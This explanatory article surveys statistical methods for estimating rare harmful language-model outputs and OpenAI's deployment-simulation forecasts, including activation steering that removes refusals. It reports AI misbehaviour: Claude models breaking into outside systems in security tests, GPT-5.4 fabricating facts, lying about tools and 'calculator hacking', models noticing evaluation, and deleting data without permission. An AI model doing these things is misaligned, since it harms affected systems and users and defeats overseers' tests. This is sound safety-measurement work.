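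An estimate of the total number of harmful outputs is most precise when the number of reviews in each group is proportional to √(N × M), where N is the number of outputs in the group and M is the number of harmful ones. For the example service, this puts 84% of the reviews in the unflagged group, even though reviewers will find almost nothing harmful there. A margin of ±20% then takes about 3 million reviews, compared with 9.6 million for an even split.

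| Screen | Reviews needed for a margin of ±20% |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 million |
| 78% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 3 million |
| 78% sensitivity, 0.1% false positives | 2.4 million |
| 96% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 850,000 |

Reducing false alarms tenfold saves only a fifth of the work, while raising sensitivity to 96% saves more than two-thirds. A safety team that reads flagged conversations to find offenders has the opposite priority, because false alarms waste most of its time. A developer won't know M in advance and has to guess it from a pilot study. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

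Two-phase sampling here is a form of stratified sampling, which divides a population into groups and samples each one separately. A developer can use more than two groups if the screen gives each conversation a score. Suppose 90 million of the unflagged conversations are near misses, with scores just below the cutoff, and that 2,000 of the 2,200 missed cases are among them. Treating the near misses as a third group would reduce the number of reviews from 3 million to about 1.2 million. The developer could also group conversations by subject and review more of those about medicines.

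*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search that Anthropic ran after Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

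Finding all four is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to show that the search catches nearly all of them. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The second stage also covered only flagged transcripts, so Anthropic would need to review a random sample of the other 472 million to estimate how much the first scan missed. Anthropic's purpose was to find incidents and notify the victims, so this matters less than it would for estimating a rate.

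### When the careful reviewers are wrong

Two-phase sampling corrects for the screen's false positives, but the reviewers' own false positives can still distort the estimate. Suppose the reviewers wrongly call one harmless conversation in 1,000 harmful. They would find about 50 false cases among the 50,000 sampled unflagged conversations, which would scale up to 990,000 harmful outputs that never happened. A second reviewer can catch careless mistakes with little extra work, because only about 140 conversations from the two samples would need rechecking.

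Another reading won't help as much if people disagree about what counts as harmful. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing coins. The replies involved serious mental-health situations, and clinicians would presumably agree more often on ordinary conversations. But rare harmful outputs probably include many borderline cases like these. If two clinicians disagree about a quarter of such cases, the total depends heavily on whether the auditor counts outputs that either clinician objects to or only those that both do. The auditor can at least publish both totals.

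### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine cheap and careful grading, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. A model labels a huge number of conversations and people label a small random sample of them. With 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the simplest version is

estimate = average model label + average of (human label − model label),

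where the first average covers everything and the second covers only the sample that people labelled. If the model flags 1% of all conversations but people reject nearly all of those flags in the sample, the second term removes nearly all of the 1%. The model can be badly wrong without biasing the result. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists the prevalence of diseases and the grading of language models among its uses.

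The human sample has to represent the same traffic. If people label only the conversations that a safety team escalated, the correction will be wrong for everything else. Most of this work assumes a fixed sampling scheme, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), but newer versions use earlier results to help choose which items people label next.

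For rare harm, the simplest version of the correction gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the model. If people labeled 100,000 random conversations from the example service, the sample would contain about 1,000 of the model's false alarms, and chance alone would make that number vary by about 32 either way. Each sampled conversation represents 10,000, so the estimate would have a standard error of about 316,000 harmful outputs, compared with 10,000 for the human labels alone.

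An improved method, PPI++, avoids this by adjusting the weight given to the grader's labels. When harm is rare, the share of human labels it saves is roughly the grader's sensitivity multiplied by its precision. For the example service this is 78% of 0.08%, or about 0.06%, so 100,000 human labels with the grader's help are as informative as about 100,060 without it. A grader with the same sensitivity would halve the number of human labels needed only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 230,000 harmless conversations. For the topic that comes up in 10% of conversations, the same grader with its 1% false-positive rate would save about two-thirds of the human labels.

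Most published successes involve estimating how often common things occur. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that lets an auditor check the confidence interval after every label and stop when it is narrow enough. With help from three inexpensive models, the method estimated the share of misinformation in a set of news headlines using 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the best competing method. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, and the target interval was 10 percentage points wide, which would be too wide to be useful for a rate of 0.001%.

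Even for common outcomes, more model labels don't always help. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) examined 39,716 comparisons in which people had chosen the better of two models' answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with the human choice only 68% of the time. The study therefore trained a classifier to predict where GPT-5.2 would agree with people, and used GPT-5.2's labels only there. Finding where a model's labels are reliable is harder for rare harm, because there are so few confirmed cases to learn from.

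### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Many of these difficulties affect the estimates that OpenAI published for ChatGPT in October 2025. The first two rows below cover signs of distress or attachment in users' messages, not harmful outputs. The other rows cover ChatGPT's replies.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
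| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in replies below OpenAI's standard, real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies that met the standard on difficult tests, graded by a model | 92%, up from 27% | 91%, up from 77% | 97%, up from 50% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent. One person can appear in several columns, so the shares can't be added to get a total. The technology newsletter Platformer applied the shares to the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week and got 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with a possibly unhealthy bond to ChatGPT, and 1.2 million whose conversations indicated suicidal plans.

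OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the numbers significantly, and that later figures may not be comparable. It didn't publish its detector's sensitivity or false-positive rate, or say whether it had corrected the estimates for errors. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would produce the whole 0.01% for psychosis and mania even if there were no real cases. A cautious detector might instead miss most people in distress, in which case the true share of people would be higher than 0.07%.

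Estimates of users are more vulnerable to false positives than estimates of messages if one flagged message is enough to count a person, because each message is another chance for a mistake. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 messages, someone who sent 70 ordinary messages in a week would have a 0.07% chance of being wrongly counted. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the share of users would change each of Platformer's totals by 80,000 people.

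The reported improvements in ChatGPT's replies also depend on graders. OpenAI uses the same detailed guides to teach the model how to respond and to track how well it does, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the guides in ways that don't help users. The clinicians, who provide a more independent check, found smaller improvements. But they compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the figures for real traffic and the automated tests are relative to an earlier GPT-5, so the gap doesn't show that the automated grader was too generous. It would be more informative for clinicians to grade a random sample of replies from real traffic before and after the update, without knowing which were which.

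A year later, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to 凤凰网, the report found that teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. The figures in 凤凰网's coverage don't include a new estimate of how many users show signs of distress or how often ChatGPT answers them badly.

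## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

The example service's developer needs a random sample of 9.6 million conversations to estimate the rate of harmful outputs to within 20%, because it has to wait for failures to turn up. But it can also run the model as often as it likes and make failures more frequent than in ordinary use. If it knows how much more frequent they are, it can calculate the rate in ordinary use.

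### Rare prompts and rare answers

A harmful output can be rare because few people send the prompt (the user's text) that triggers it, or because the model seldom gives a bad answer to a common prompt. A language model writes an answer one token, meaning a word or piece of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. If two people ask the same question about chloride, only one of them may get an answer that recommends eating bromide.

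The overall rate combines both kinds of rarity:

rate = sum over all prompts of (share of conversations with that prompt × probability of a harmful answer to it).

The example service's rate of one in 100,000 could mean that one prompt in 100,000 always gets a harmful answer. A developer who found that prompt could reproduce the failure at once. The same rate could mean that every prompt gets a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries. In that case, a developer who checked a user's complaint by asking the same question would get a harmless answer and might conclude that the user was mistaken.

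Safety tests that ask each question once can easily miss rare harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 plainly harmful requests from the public test StrongREJECT. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with randomly sampled tokens, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

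### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate a rare event without waiting for it. The developer alters a copy of the model so that it fails more often, draws answers from the copy, and gives each harmful answer a weight that corrects for the alteration. For n answers the estimate is

estimate = (1/n) × sum of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the original model would write answer x, q(x) is the probability that the altered copy would write it, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not.

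Suppose the original model recommends eating bromide in one of every 100,000 answers to a certain question, and the altered copy does so in one of every ten. If the alteration raised the probability of every such answer by the same factor of 10,000, each one gets a weight of 0.0001. Among 1,000 answers from the copy, about 100 would be harmful. Their weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives the original model's rate of one in 100,000. The 95% margin of error is about ±19% of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need more than 9.6 million answers to match that margin.

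That example is ideal because the weights are all equal. Now suppose that 60% of the original model's harmful answers recommend bromide and 40% recommend another poisonous salt. The altered copy still recommends bromide in one answer in ten, but it recommends the other salt in only one answer in a million, compared with four in a million for the original. A developer who draws 1,000 answers from the copy never sees the other salt in 999 of every 1,000 attempts. The estimate is then about 40% too low, even though its margin of error looks acceptable. In the remaining attempt, one answer with a weight of 4 pushes the estimate to about 400 times the true rate.

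These errors cancel out over many attempts, so the estimate is unbiased, but any single estimate can be far off. Its standard error is about 13 times the true rate, compared with about 10 times for 1,000 answers from the original model, so using the altered copy makes the estimate less precise here. If the altered copy could never recommend the other salt, the estimate would stay 40% too low however many answers the developer drew.

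Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into these two parts. If r is the share of the altered copy's answers that are harmful, and μ is the true rate, then

variance of the estimate = (μ²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

D measures how much the copy's mix of harmful answers differs from the original's. It is zero in the bromide example and about 16,000 when the example includes the other salt. A developer can measure r easily, but D depends mostly on answers that the copy hardly ever writes. The weights in a batch can therefore look stable even when the estimate is badly wrong.

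Long answers are more likely to have large weights, because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the original model's probability is 5% higher than the copy's at each of 200 tokens, the answer's weight is 1.05 to the power of 200, or about 17,000.

### Making a model misbehave on purpose

Angell and colleagues made their altered copies by activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model, called activations, while it writes. They compared activations on harmful and harmless requests and found a pattern associated with refusing. Partly removing this pattern makes the model more willing to comply. To keep the copy close to the original, they could mix the two models' probabilities at each token or let the original take over after the first part of an answer. They chose the settings on a tenth of the StrongREJECT requests, then used one altered copy for all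 the requests.

The estimates from 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples across their tests, and say that 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked on innocent but leading questions, where the failures were flattery and made-up facts, and it helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

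These comparisons are less informative about the rarest failures. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear once, on average, in the 10,000 ordinary answers. If it appeared exactly once, the true probability could be anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests that had no harmful ordinary answers. The grader's false positives can inflate these estimates, as they do in a random audit.

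Small changes in wording had large effects on the estimates. Grok-3 rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewrites were not designed to trick the models. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully was five in a trillion, compared with 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewrite. The first figure is far too small to check by ordinary sampling, and it could be that low because the altered copy of the model missed the usual kind of harmful answer. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers after fewer samples.

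Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event, with a penalty for differing too much from the original. Most of their events were a chosen token appearing somewhere in an answer, because they could calculate the true probability accurately even at one in a billion. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. On GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of estimates based on 128 answers each fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average.

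A factor of 16 is a wide margin, but an estimate that rough could still be useful for something that happens once in a billion answers. The bigger difficulty is that a chosen token is easy to target. Yang and colleagues could use the token's probability to guide training even before the token appeared, but nobody has an equally good signal for bad advice about epilepsy medicine.

### How closely altered copies match real failures

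Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested in *PosteriorBench* whether altered copies of a model fail in the same ways as the original. They drew a billion answers from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 50 million for each of 20 real user prompts. They searched the answers for seven simple behaviours, such as swearing or mentioning ChatGPT, and chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. This gave them thousands of genuine cases to compare with each method's output.

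No method was accurate with few runs of the model. Methods that only wrote new instructions for the model or steered its activations stopped improving after about 100,000 runs. Training the model on genuine cases eventually worked better, but it took about a million runs to match the other methods.

One task was to reproduce the swearing that appears in about one in 18,000 answers when a user asks what "get sandbagged" means. The genuine cases that Xun and colleagues print are ordinary explanations with a swear word in them. A steered copy of the model wrote near-gibberish, while a copy trained on genuine cases came much closer but took 3.7 million runs to build. That many ordinary answers would contain about 200 genuine cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%, so the developer would hardly need the altered copy.

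This seems to conflict with Angell and colleagues' success with steering. A likely reason is that removing a model's tendency to refuse exposes an answer it could already write, whereas there is no similar tendency to remove that would make a model swear in a definition. Xun and colleagues found that whether steering failed depended more on the behaviour than on how rare it was. They also found that combining a method with the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, improved every method they tried this with. The copies whose failures looked most like genuine ones gave the most accurate probability estimates.

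More serious behaviour was harder to reproduce. Xun and colleagues used a grader to look for direct encouragement of suicide and for false claims to have a body, each of which occurred in fewer than one answer in 1,000. Every method did worse on these than on the main tasks. Even when explicitly instructed to encourage suicide, the model did so in less than the 10% of answers that the benchmark requires.

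### Multilevel splitting

Adaptive multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If every answer that passes a high threshold must also pass the lower ones, the probability of passing the highest is a product:

P(final level) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(final level, given the one before).

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) used a version of this to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 produces at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short random prompt. Its framework, RARETRAP, began with 1,000 prompts, and the 100 longest responses had at least 878 tokens. RARETRAP made small random changes to the prompts that produced those 100 responses, kept only changes that still led to at least 878 tokens, and built up a new set of 1,000 prompts. It then repeated the process with higher thresholds.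 The longest tenth of responses passed 1,719 tokens in the second set and 8,118 in the third. In the fourth and last set, about a third reached 20,000. Multiplying the fractions from the four sets, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, gives about one in 3,000.

This took 3,700 responses. Ordinary sampling with that many responses would have found about one case. The 95% margin would be about ±33% if the samples were independent, but it is wider because many prompts are variations on one another. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 responses. In four tests on open models, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling, but Eshra and colleagues don't claim to have confirmed that estimates of much smaller probabilities are accurate.

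Very long responses waste money, but they are less harmful than advice to replace salt with bromide, which can poison someone. Splitting suits length because length increases gradually, so a response of 8,000 tokens is clearly closer to the target than one of 800. But it is hard to say which of two harmless answers about salt is closer to recommending bromide. A grader could score them for danger, but an answer might score high only because it mentions bromide to warn against it.

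*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting while the model is still writing. The method pauses generation at intervals, groups similar unfinished answers, and gives each group about the same number of continuations, so unusual beginnings get more attempts than they would by chance. Each copy carries a share of its group's probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the grouping is poor.

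One test of the method used a tiny story-writing model that gave a toxic ending to one opening about 1.24 times in 100,000. The method's two best versions estimated 1.25 and 1.29 in 100,000, averaged over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. A single run is much less reliable than these averages, which use more than half a million samples, because results from single runs varied by more than the estimate itself. The gain over ordinary sampling was only about twofold. The figure of 1.24 also rests on about 13 cases, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. When the method grouped unfinished stories only by how toxic they already were, it did worse than ordinary sampling.

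Developers could also regrade old samples from Liu and colleagues' method if they later change their definition of harm or discover a new kind. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity after collecting their samples, which raised the true probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. The best versions of their method gave an estimate of 28.5 from the reused samples. Samples collected by Angell and colleagues' method gave 12.1, because that method had concentrated on the original kind of failure.

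### Searching for rare prompts

Many of these papers build on Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's 2025 work on low-probability estimation, which considers only rare prompts. In their setup, the model always picks its most likely next token, and they estimate how often a random prompt makes it pick a particular one. Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that one group of Wu and Hilton's methods searches for prompts that trigger the token and then applies importance sampling. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no trigger, so the estimate is zero.

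Another of Wu and Hilton's methods splits the activations from each prompt into two parts and recombines the parts across prompts, so 1,000 prompts give a million combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which they often aren't, and it tends to overestimate the probabilities of rare outputs.

Parulekar and Liu's alternative, GA-AMLS, applies multilevel splitting to the activations. They tested it on models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest choosing between the two methods according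 to which error would be worse. That seems sensible, though a safety team that always chose the higher estimate would sometimes spend its time on the wrong problem.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling to find the prompts on which a model is most likely to fail. It reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for error rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. It also found that the failure rates of models with more than 99.9% accuracy still differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

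### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer may want to know, before release, how bad the worst prompt will be among far more prompts than it can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. For each test prompt they estimate p, the probability of a harmful answer. They then convert it to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. If Q(n) is the level of risk that only one prompt in n exceeds, the line is

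−log(−log Q(n)) = A + B × log n.

This means that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the exponent of the highest risk among them shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Among 10,000 prompts, it would shrink by another third, to −2.67, a risk of about one in 460. Among 100,000 prompts, the riskiest would get a harmful answer about one time in 60.

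Jones and colleagues used a Claude model to write 100,000 prompts seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less compute than grading many answers. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, and compared their line's forecasts with those of a simpler model that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

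| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen risk | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, although 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The line underestimated the worst risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it is safer. In a smaller test that counted useful instructions in sampled answers, the line's average error was much lower, at 0.17 orders of magnitude.

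Jones and colleagues never forecast across more than three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test prompts to the example service's billion conversations a week would mean forecasting across six. A forecast that at least one failure will occur also isn't much help to a service that already has 10,000 failures a week. It is more useful for a failure that a developer can't accept even once, such as giving a user working instructions for a biological weapon.

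### Whether test prompts match real use

These methods all estimate risk for prompts that somebody has chosen. To convert the results into a failure rate for actual users, a developer needs to know how often people send each kind of prompt, which software engineers call the operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) includes this profile in its definition of a model's failure probability.

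Getting the profile wrong can matter more than sampling error. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 on the example service begins with a high-risk prompt. These prompts get a harmful answer 0.9% of the time, while all others get one one time in a million, so the overall rate is one in 100,000. The developer's estimate will be about nine times too high if high-risk prompts make up 1% of the test, and ten times too low if the test contains none. Drawing more answers to the same prompts won't correct either error.

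Most of the test prompts in these studies are very different from ordinary use. StrongREJECT contains requests for harmful help, and Jones and colleagues used a model to generate their prompts about dangerous substances. They assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and suggest that past conversations or a small trial release could supply suitable prompts. Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts from random numbers, and Sonnet 4.6's safety filter blocked 73% of them. When they used a different model to generate the prompts, some estimates changed by a factor of more than 50. They describe their results as controlled comparisons between models, not estimates of how often users see the behaviour.

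The developer could draw prompts at random from real conversations and estimate the risk of each. This would be simpler than sorting real prompts into groups and weighting each group by its share of use, as in a stratified sample. The groups would have to be very narrow, because Angell and colleagues' rewrites show that two wordings of one question can differ in risk by several orders of magnitude.

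In the example with high-risk prompts, 10,000 real prompts with exactly known risks would give as precise an estimate as about 1.2 million ordinary conversations. Far fewer people's conversations would have to be read, but this wouldn't necessarily save computing, because 500 answers per prompt would mean generating and grading 5 million answers. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts that look safe, which would help if those prompts really are safe.

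Most of the tests also cover only one prompt and one answer at a time. In a long conversation, each answer affects what the user types next, so a developer would also need a model of the user. The importance weights would multiply over every turn. Deployment simulation, which replays past conversations through a new model, at least starts from what real people typed.

### Access to the model

The methods differ in what they require from the company that runs the model.

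| Method | What is rare | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answer | Model weights |
| Yang and colleagues | Answer | Model weights, with the ability to train a copy |
| Liu and colleagues | Answer | Control over unfinished answers, and activations for the best results |
| Wu and Hilton | Prompt | Model internals |
| Parulekar and Liu | Prompt | Activations |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompt and answer | Output probabilities, or many answers to each prompt |
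| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt | Only prompts and answers |

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models, the numbers that make up a trained model, secret. Unless a company cooperates, outside researchers can use most of these methods only on open models. Published tests on open models mostly use small ones that answer without reasoning first. If a model wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer, there would be many more opportunities for errors in the importance weights.

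Outsiders can still ask a commercial assistant the same question many times. If a researcher asked the chloride question 10,000 times and never got a harmful answer, the rule of three would put the risk for that wording below about three in 10,000. If a million people asked it, up to about 300 of them could still get a harmful answer.

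## Replaying past conversations through a new model

Developers can get realistic test prompts by reusing conversations that people have already had. OpenAI now does this before it releases a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method, which they call deployment simulation. They cut off old ChatGPT conversations after one of the user's messages, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to forecast how often users would get them after release. A replay includes everything the user had typed up to that point, which the doctors in the bromide case never saw.

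### From an old conversation to a forecast

OpenAI starts with a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and deletes the rest. Before the evaluation begins, software removes account identifiers and other identifying details. The new model then writes one reply to each conversation.

An automated audit searches the new model's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The team adds any important new kind to its list, finalizes the instructions for the model that grades each category, and counts the flagged replies. After release, it applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

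Williams and colleagues used about 200,000 conversations each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4, for a total of about 1.3 million. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as help with violence, replies that reinforce delusions, and encouragement of unhealthy dependence on the assistant. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished work.

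The results for the earlier models are retrospective, so GPT-5.4 is the main test. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released the model. After the release, it made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't influence the new forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

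Williams and colleagues first checked whether replay could predict which problems would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult conversations that OpenAI selected because earlier models had misbehaved in them. Nine categories over three releases gave 27 comparisons, and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Replay's one error was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a decrease but the rate rose by two-thirds.

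The gap is weaker evidence for replay than it seems. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the results gave no basis for predicting a direction. Without extremism, replay scores 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 out of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Replay also forecasts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors can be roughly ten times as big. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

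| Category | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted the increase almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Replay underestimated the rate of this behaviour 21-fold. However, Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

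Chance can't explain the miss. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three cases, and the 95% interval reaches only about 4.4 per 100,000. The forecast for emotional reliance would rest on about 21 cases, with an upper limit of 16 per 100,000, half the rate users later experienced. The forecast for delusions and mania would rest on only about six cases, so the difference between 3.1 and 5.2 per 100,000 could be due to chance.

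Replay also failed to beat a very simple forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The score that the team had registered for this comparison was

−[s × log p + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)],

where p is the forecast rate and s is the share of real replies that the grader flagged. A lower score is better. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The result is fragile, because common kinds of misbehaviour dominate the average. Without fabricated facts, replay would have won. Without lying about tools, it would have lost by two and a half times as much. It did better where rates moved, with a smaller error than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

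Replay's average score beat a forecast based on the hard prompts, with a p-value of 0.047. But the team had corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so it doesn't count this result as confirmation. With the March forecasts, the p-value was 0.13.

All of these comparisons use the same graders before and after release, so they don't show how many flagged replies were harmful. Suppose the grader for delusions flags three harmless replies in every 100,000. The forecast of 3.1 and the outcome of 5.2 would then contain only 0.1 and 2.2 real cases, and the forecast would be too low by a factor of 22 rather than about 1.7.

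### Separating the causes of error

A forecast can be wrong because people type different things to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT really runs. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. In this replay the prompts are right, so any difference from real use comes from the test environment. The full error is the product of two ratios:

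forecast / real rate = (replay of GPT-5.2's conversations / replay of GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate).

The change in prompts never accounted for more than a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking, the environment caused at least an eightfold error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. If they are right, future forecasts should be better, but they haven't yet published new ChatGPT forecasts that test this.

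An error in the environment affects forecasts of direction less, because they compare a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one. If the environment halves both rates, the comparison still correctly shows which is higher. This probably helps explain why replay predicted direction better than it predicted some of the rates.

Prompts also change while a model is in use. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's instructions. Even so, the variation suggests replaying only the most recent conversations, whereas the study used conversations from a longer period.

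Tools are harder to reproduce. An assistant that edits files or sends network requests depends on things outside the conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. In a test on coding tasks by OpenAI's staff, a judge saw a real and a simulated version and had to tell which was real. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge picked the wrong one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

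### Models that recognise a test

A replay will underestimate the rate of harmful outputs if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Williams and colleagues checked how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved schoolwork or people trying out what ChatGPT could do.

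Newer models may be more likely to notice that a replay is a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks by the company's staff. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. The originals came from several models, so OpenAI puts more weight on a test in which a judge tried to pick out the real version. The judge chose Astra's replayed version as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. The problem seems to be growing, as *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

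How much this distorts a rate depends on where the awareness occurs. In the same replay, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, and Sol received 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated, Astra had 57% fewer flags than Sol, close to the 53% across all tasks. So awareness that the models put into words probably doesn't explain the difference.

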